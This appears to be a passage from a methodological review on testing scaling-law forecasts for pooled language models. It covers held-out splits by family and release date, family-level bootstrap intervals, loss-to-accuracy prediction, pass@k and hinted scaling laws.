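Canale had to train two more runs to discover that one unlucky run had distorted a trend. Researchers who pool released models cannot rerun the training, so they rely on held-out tests like Owen's, which measure how well the fitted trend predicts results for models left out of the fit. The outcome of such a test depends on which models the researchers leave out.

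### Choosing which models to hide

The easiest test holds out a random fifth of the pool. Most held-out models are then easy to predict because the fit includes other models from the same family. Suppose that families lie above or below the common line with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that models scatter around their own family's level with a standard deviation of 2 points. A method that estimates a family's level from two of its models predicts a held-out model from that family with a typical error of √(2² + 2²/2) ≈ 2.4 points. For a model from a family outside the fit, the typical error is √(8² + 2²) ≈ 8.2 points.

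Decision trees can identify models from the same family without family labels. For example, they can single out the Pythia models by token count, because every size was trained on about 300 billion tokens. A straight-line fit in log compute cannot do this, so a random split overstates its accuracy much less.

Leaving out whole families removes this advantage. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which predicts models' scores on many tests from their scores on a few, left out one family at a time. On most of its collections of scores, models from the left-out family were harder to predict than models left out at random. On MMLU, the method chose the same few tests with or without the left-out family, so the extra error came from how that family's models differ from the rest.

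Holding out whole model families also gives fewer independent tests than the number of models suggests. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), which estimates a full benchmark score from a tenth of the questions, held out five families in turn. These families contain about 136 models but provide only five held-out tests, and more than 40% of the models are from the Qwen family.

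Neither design tests extrapolation, because the hidden models lie in the same range of compute as the others. Errors can be much larger beyond that range, as *Meta Models* (2026) found on Marin's Delphi suite, which uses one recipe throughout. Using 81 runs of at most 3 × 10²⁰ operations, its predictor fits the three-term loss formula, then corrects the result with a neural network pretrained on tables of data. When the paper hid one level of compute at a time within that range, the average error in the predicted loss was 0.0044. For larger runs, the error was 0.005 at 10²¹ operations, 0.006 at 10²² and 0.032 at 10²³, which is 333 times the top of the range. The average error on the seven larger runs was 0.149 for the uncorrected formula and 0.128 for decision trees, which cannot extrapolate.

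Holding out the latest releases tests whether the relation holds when training recipes change. Ruan and colleagues ran a strict version of this test in 2024 by publishing their formulas before the new models came out. But new models are often no larger than old ones, so passing the test is weak evidence that the relation holds at larger scales. Post-training on the test tasks can also help a trend pass. Zhang and colleagues, who fitted curves to the near-best open models, cite earlier work in which it made scores look more predictable.

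Held-out models are no longer a fair test once a researcher has used them to choose between formulas. *Small-Scale Experiments* therefore splits its models into three groups by size. It fits scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, compares methods on those of 67 to 134 million, and keeps the 268-million-parameter models for the final test.

### Resampling families instead of models

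A held-out test measures prediction error, but an interval for the trend requires estimating how much the trend would change with a different set of models. Researchers commonly estimate this with the bootstrap. They draw models at random from the pool, with replacement, until the new pool is as large as the original, refit the trend, and repeat this thousands of times. Drawing whole families instead of single models avoids treating models from the same family as independent evidence.

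In a hypothetical example, six families have eight models each. Three families, trained with 10²² operations, average 30, 40 and 50 points. The other three, trained with 10²⁴, average 50, 60 and 70. In every family, four models score 2 points above the family average and four score 2 points below. The trend is (60 − 40)/2 = 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, which predicts 80 points at 10²⁶ operations.

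At each level of compute, the variance between family averages is 66.7 and the variance within families is 4. When models are resampled, the variance of the average is the sum of these divided by the 24 models at that level, or 2.9. When families are resampled, it is 66.7 divided by the 3 families, or 22.2. The table shows the resulting 95% intervals, with the number of models or families at each level held fixed.

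| Method (constructed data) | Standard error of the trend | Interval for the trend | Interval for the score at 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling 48 models | 1.2 | 7.6 to 12.4 | 72 to 88 |
| Resampling six families | 3.3 | 3.5 to 16.5 | 59 to 101 |
| t-interval from six family averages | 4.1 | −1.3 to 21.3 | 44 to 116 |

Resampling families makes the interval for the trend 2.7 times as wide. This interval is still too narrow, because resampling only three numbers understates how much they vary. The last row corrects for this with the t-distribution, which allows for small samples, and its interval for the trend includes zero. Adding more tuned variants to each family would shrink only the first interval. The upper limits above 100 come from fitting a straight line instead of an S-curve.

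Cai and colleagues also treat the family as the unit in their prediction intervals, drawing a level for each family, but the intervals depend on the families being independent.

### Changing the fit

No bootstrap interval covers the possibility that the formula is wrong, so a researcher also has to vary the fit and watch what moves.

The simplest variation drops one family at a time. In the constructed example, the trend ranges from 7.5 to 12.5 points, depending on which family is missing. Comparing these estimates shows which families the result depends on, but their range is not a confidence interval.

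*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) uses synthetic runs to show that a forecast's uncertainty grows with the logarithm of the distance from the fitted range. If the exponent α in a power law is uncertain by 0.02, the part of the loss above the floor is uncertain by a factor of 100^0.02, or about 10%, at 100 times the compute, and by about 20% at 10,000 times. This calculation treats the floor as known. Estimating the floor adds more uncertainty, and errors in the floor are correlated with errors in the other constants.

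*Small-Scale Experiments* measured the effect of the floor on real models by fitting separate laws to independent sets of 128 runs, with each set covering models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The laws agreed closely near the data but diverged further out because their estimates of the floor varied widely. The choice of formula can also change which design is predicted to be better. The same paper compared placing the normalisation layers before or after the main operation in each block, and placing them before was better at every size tested. When each design was given its own floor, the extrapolated curves eventually crossed and placing the layers after became better, but when both shared one floor, the curves never crossed. The data can't show which assumption is right, so the forecast of a crossing is not reliable.

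A researcher can also move the cutoff that separates the fitted models from the held-out ones. If the forecast for the largest models changes each time another size is added to the fit, it is not yet stable. The lower end of the range is worth moving too, because *Small-Scale Experiments* found that small models are much harder to tune. Only 7.9% of the random settings tried at 4 million parameters came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, against 28.1% at 134 million. The paper could not recover a reliable scaling law with 4 or 16 settings per size, and the law was accurate only with 256. Outsiders rarely know how thoroughly a developer tuned the models at each size. If the slope falls when the researcher drops the smallest models, poor tuning of those models may have steepened it.

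A pool can also cover a wide range of compute and still leave a forecast undetermined. Suppose every model trains on k tokens per parameter, so that D = kN, and the two exponents in the three-term loss formula are equal. The formula becomes

L = E + (A + B·k^(−α))/N^α.

Only the sum A + B/k^α affects the loss, so the data cannot separate A from B. At k = 20 tokens per parameter and α = 0.35, the pairs A = 500, B = 2,000 and A = 800, B = 1,144 both give a sum of about 1,201 and identical losses at every size. But for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 tokens per parameter, the first pair predicts a loss 0.48 above the floor and the second predicts 0.64. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* finds that adding a term for the interaction between size and data does not fix this problem. A pooled fit is therefore safe to extrapolate only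 to tokens-per-parameter ratios that its models cover.

The last check compares the trend with a forecast that uses no scaling law. For a model larger than any in the pool, that forecast could be the best result so far, which is Choshen and colleagues' baseline. For a new model within the pool's range, it could be the score of the existing model closest in compute. A trend that does not beat these baselines on held-out models is no use for forecasting, however well it fits.

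### Why accuracy is harder to extrapolate than loss

Among small models, loss falls steadily with scale, but accuracy is still on the flat lower end of the S-curve, so fitting the curve to their accuracy requires estimating its slope from a few correct answers.

Consider an invented test of 1,000 free-form questions, on which models trained with 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations score 1% and 2%. An S-curve through these points predicts a score of 7.7% at 10²³ operations. The standard errors of the two scores are about 0.3 and 0.4 points, so the same models could easily have scored 0.7% and 2.5%, in which case the curve would predict 25%. Adding more small models does not help much if they all score near zero. The problem is worse on a four-option multiple-choice test, because small models' scores differ from the 25% guessing rate by less than the noise.

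### From size to loss, then from loss to accuracy

One way around the problem is to predict loss first and then convert it into accuracy. The best evidence for this method comes from controlled suites, where data and architecture stay the same, so the errors below show how accurate it can be without differences between model families.

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three datasets. They fitted a law for loss, then a curve for the average error rate on 17 tasks:

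error = ε − k·e^(−γL),

where L is the loss and ε, k and γ are constants. Five small runs were enough to predict the loss of a 6.9-billion-parameter model to within 0.7%. With a 1.4-billion-parameter model added to the second step, the method predicted the large model's average error rate to within 0.05% of its value. Without that model, the miss grew to 10.64%.

The comparison is useful because the target and the five small runs are the same in both cases. The largest of those runs used about 1/280 of the target's compute, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model used about 1/24. Over the longer distance, the loss forecast still worked and the accuracy forecast did not. (Errors in loss look small as percentages, but the change from 0.05% to 10.64% does not depend on that.)

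Averages also hide large prediction errors on single tasks. Predictions of the HellaSwag error rate were off by 26%, 80% and 82% on the three datasets, while predictions of the 17-task average were off by only 0.05% to 2.94%.

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted the accuracy of two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on individual tasks. They trained a "ladder" of 16 smaller models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and four amounts of text per size. They fitted the three-term formula to the loss on the correct answer to each task's questions, rather than to general loss, then used about 1,400 checkpoints to fit an S-curve from that loss to accuracy. The whole ladder used 1% of the targets' compute, and its largest run used about 1/80 of the compute of the 7-billion-parameter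 model and 1/200 of that of the 13-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Actual accuracy, 13B | Predicted accuracy, 13B | Error, 13B (points) | Error, 7B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.6 | 51.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| PIQA | 83.0 | 82.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Social IQa | 61.6 | 59.9 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| HellaSwag | 83.2 | 85.3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.1 | 77.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 48.6 | 44.9 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
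| ARC-Easy | 87.2 | 77.2 | 10.0 | 8.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 63.8 | 52.7 | 11.1 | 10.4 |

The average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. On the two ARC tests, the first step overestimated the loss and the second underestimated the accuracy for a given loss, so the errors added up. Scores on the four tasks with the largest errors also tended to vary more between neighbouring checkpoints.

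Bhagia and colleagues made extrapolation easier in two ways. They left out BoolQ and Winogrande because the ladder models' scores on these tasks did not improve steadily with scale. They also scored models by which answer text had the highest probability, a format in which small models perform above chance. When models have to choose an answer letter, accuracy stays at chance until they have several billion parameters.

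Gadre and colleagues evaluated 46 tasks, but their average used only 17 on which some small model scored at least 10 points above chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked at all 46 separately and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly as loss fell. On the others, scores fell, rose then fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend. Some of these are presumably tasks that no model of up to 6.9 billion parameters can do, and they might scale smoothly at larger sizes.

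The same task can also behave differently in two studies. On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell with scale in Gadre and colleagues' data but rose cleanly in another controlled study, whose models were trained on some of the same text but were given more answer choices. BoolQ showed no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of loss. Since two controlled studies differed in these ways, a pool with dozens of recipes is likely to contain more such differences.

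Two-step prediction has another weakness when a pooled dataset includes models from different developers, because researchers have no neutral text on which to measure loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, two web-based datasets. When they measured loss on C4 text, both groups followed the same trend on HellaSwag. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models appeared much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a reading test, changing the text reversed which group appeared better. *Small-Scale Experiments* therefore claims that equal loss means equal ability only among models with the same training data.

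### Giving small models more attempts

Another approach changes the test so that small models score above zero. If a model gets many attempts at a question, even a weak one sometimes succeeds. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* uses the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, averaged over questions, and calls it pass@k. Its simplest law is

−ln(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀·C^(−α),

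with separate constants for each k. The paper fitted it to Pythia checkpoints on 128 questions from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, with up to 10,000 attempts per question.

On GSM8K, the trend became simpler with more attempts, as the fitted floor E₀ fell from about 2 with one attempt to nearly zero by 100. A floor of 2 would mean that no amount of compute could raise the pass rate above e^(−2), or 14%, but much stronger models from other families solve most GSM8K questions. The high fitted floor probably indicates that the small models' single-attempt scores contain little information about the upper end of the curve.

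In the paper's back-test on Pythia, using more attempts did not make it possible to extrapolate further. The largest fitted checkpoint had to be within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute with 1 or 100 attempts, and within about one and a half with 10,000. Even within that range, the error at small k levelled off at about 10% of −ln(pass@k). For a true pass rate of 5%, an error of that size gives a prediction between 3.7% and 6.7%.

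A third law replaces compute with the probability that the model gives to a worked solution. On GSM8K, its constants hardly changed when the paper fitted it only to models with five orders of magnitude less compute than the target. On MATH, the exponent was stable over only two orders of magnitude. Despite the stable constants, its forecasts were only about as accurate as those of the other laws. Using it to forecast a model's performance before training would also require predicting the probability that the model will give to the worked solutions.

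### Hints that lift small models off the floor

Extra attempts are expensive, and a model may still never solve a hard question. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, instead give models part of the answer. A hint level H sets how much help they get, with H = 0 meaning the original test. They used three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt, so H = 0.5 reveals half of it.
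- Masking shows the whole solution but hides a random share of its words.
- Logit mixing adds H times a stronger model's scores for each possible next token to the tested model's own scores.

On the Delphi suite, GSM8K scores without hints stay near zero until 10²² operations. When masking hides half the words of the solution, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ operations upward scores above 7%. van Adrichem and colleagues fit all the hint levels together with

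accuracy = max(F, L + (U − L)·σ(β₁·c + β₂·H + β₃)),

where c is the logarithm of compute or of model size, F is a floor, and L and U are the lower and upper limits of the S-curve. Setting H to zero gives the forecast for the original test. The method works because one slope for scale, β₁, applies at every hint level. Hinted scores from small models can therefore determine a slope that their unhinted scores cannot. This assumes that a given amount of help is worth the same increase in scale everywhere along the curve.

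van Adrichem and colleagues tested the method on Delphi and on post-trained Qwen and Gemma families, with GSM8K, the AIME mathematics competition and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The median error was 4.3 points, against 21 for a standard S-curve fitted to unhinted scores from the same models. An average of the truncation and masking forecasts beat the standard curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. In the worst case for the standard curve, it predicted nearly 100% for Qwen2.5's 32-billion-parameter model from the two smallest sizes. The actual score was 12%, a miss of 88.2 points, and the hinted forecast missed by 3.0.

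The standard curve also failed the moving-cutoff check on Delphi, where the largest model scored 25.9% on GSM8K. When fitted to the three smallest models, the curve overestimated that score. When fitted to models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, it underestimated the score by 13 points, and adding models up to 10²² operations only reduced the error to 12 points. A hinted law based on logit mixing came within 3 points using only models up to 10²⁰ operations, a thousandth of the largest model's compute.

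The main comparisons exclude families in which every model already scores above zero, which give a standard curve the most usable data, so the 21-point median describes hard cases. On Delphi, when the forecast went beyond ten times the compute, masking alone predicted too low and truncation alone too high, and their average did well partly because the errors cancelled. Logit mixing needs a strong teacher that uses the same tokens, and using models from within the post-trained families as teachers gave poor forecasts.

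Random variation between runs also affects the error. On Delphi, logit mixing had a mean error of 3.3 points with several seeds averaged at each level of compute and 10.2 points with one seed per level, which is all that most released families offer. Delphi was the only true scaling suite among the five families, so van Adrichem and colleagues could not tell whether errors on the other four came from the method or from differences between sizes within those families.

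Each hinted law covers a single family, so it is an alternative to pooling. Two models tested at eleven hint levels give 22 scores, which is enough to fit the six constants, but any peculiarity of those two models affects all 22. The method also requires verified worked solutions, which few leaderboards provide.

### Matching the test to the claim

A held-out test supports a claim only over the kind of gap it covered. If a trend accurately predicts models trained with ten times the compute of the largest model used to fit it, the test supports extrapolation only that far. Errors can grow quickly beyond that point, as they did on Delphi. The table lists claims roughly from easiest to hardest to support.

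| Claim based on a pooled estimate | Test it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A missing middle size of a family in the pool will score about this much | Hide random models that have siblings in the fit | An unusual run at that size |
| A model from a new family, within the pool's range of compute, will score about this much | Hide whole families, and resample families for the interval | Few families, and recipes unlike any in the pool |
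| A larger model in a known family will score about this much | Hide the largest size in every family, along with its tuned versions | A poorly tuned small model, or different data at the larger size |
| Next year's models will score about this much at a level of compute already in the pool | Hide the latest releases, and repeat the test with fresh questions | A change in training recipes, or tuning toward the benchmark |
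| Models with ten times the compute of today's largest will score about this much | Hide the top tenfold range, move the cutoff, try several curve shapes and compare with a no-law baseline | A ceiling or floor that the data do not yet reveal |
| Models with 100 times the compute or more will score about this much | Hide the top hundredfold range, then publish a forecast before the larger models exist | Too few models left to fit, and changes in recipe along the way |
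| Larger models will start to solve a test on which every model in the pool is near chance | Use many attempts, hints or task loss within one family, with several seeds, and check against a larger model | The link between the easier measure and the real test may change with scale |
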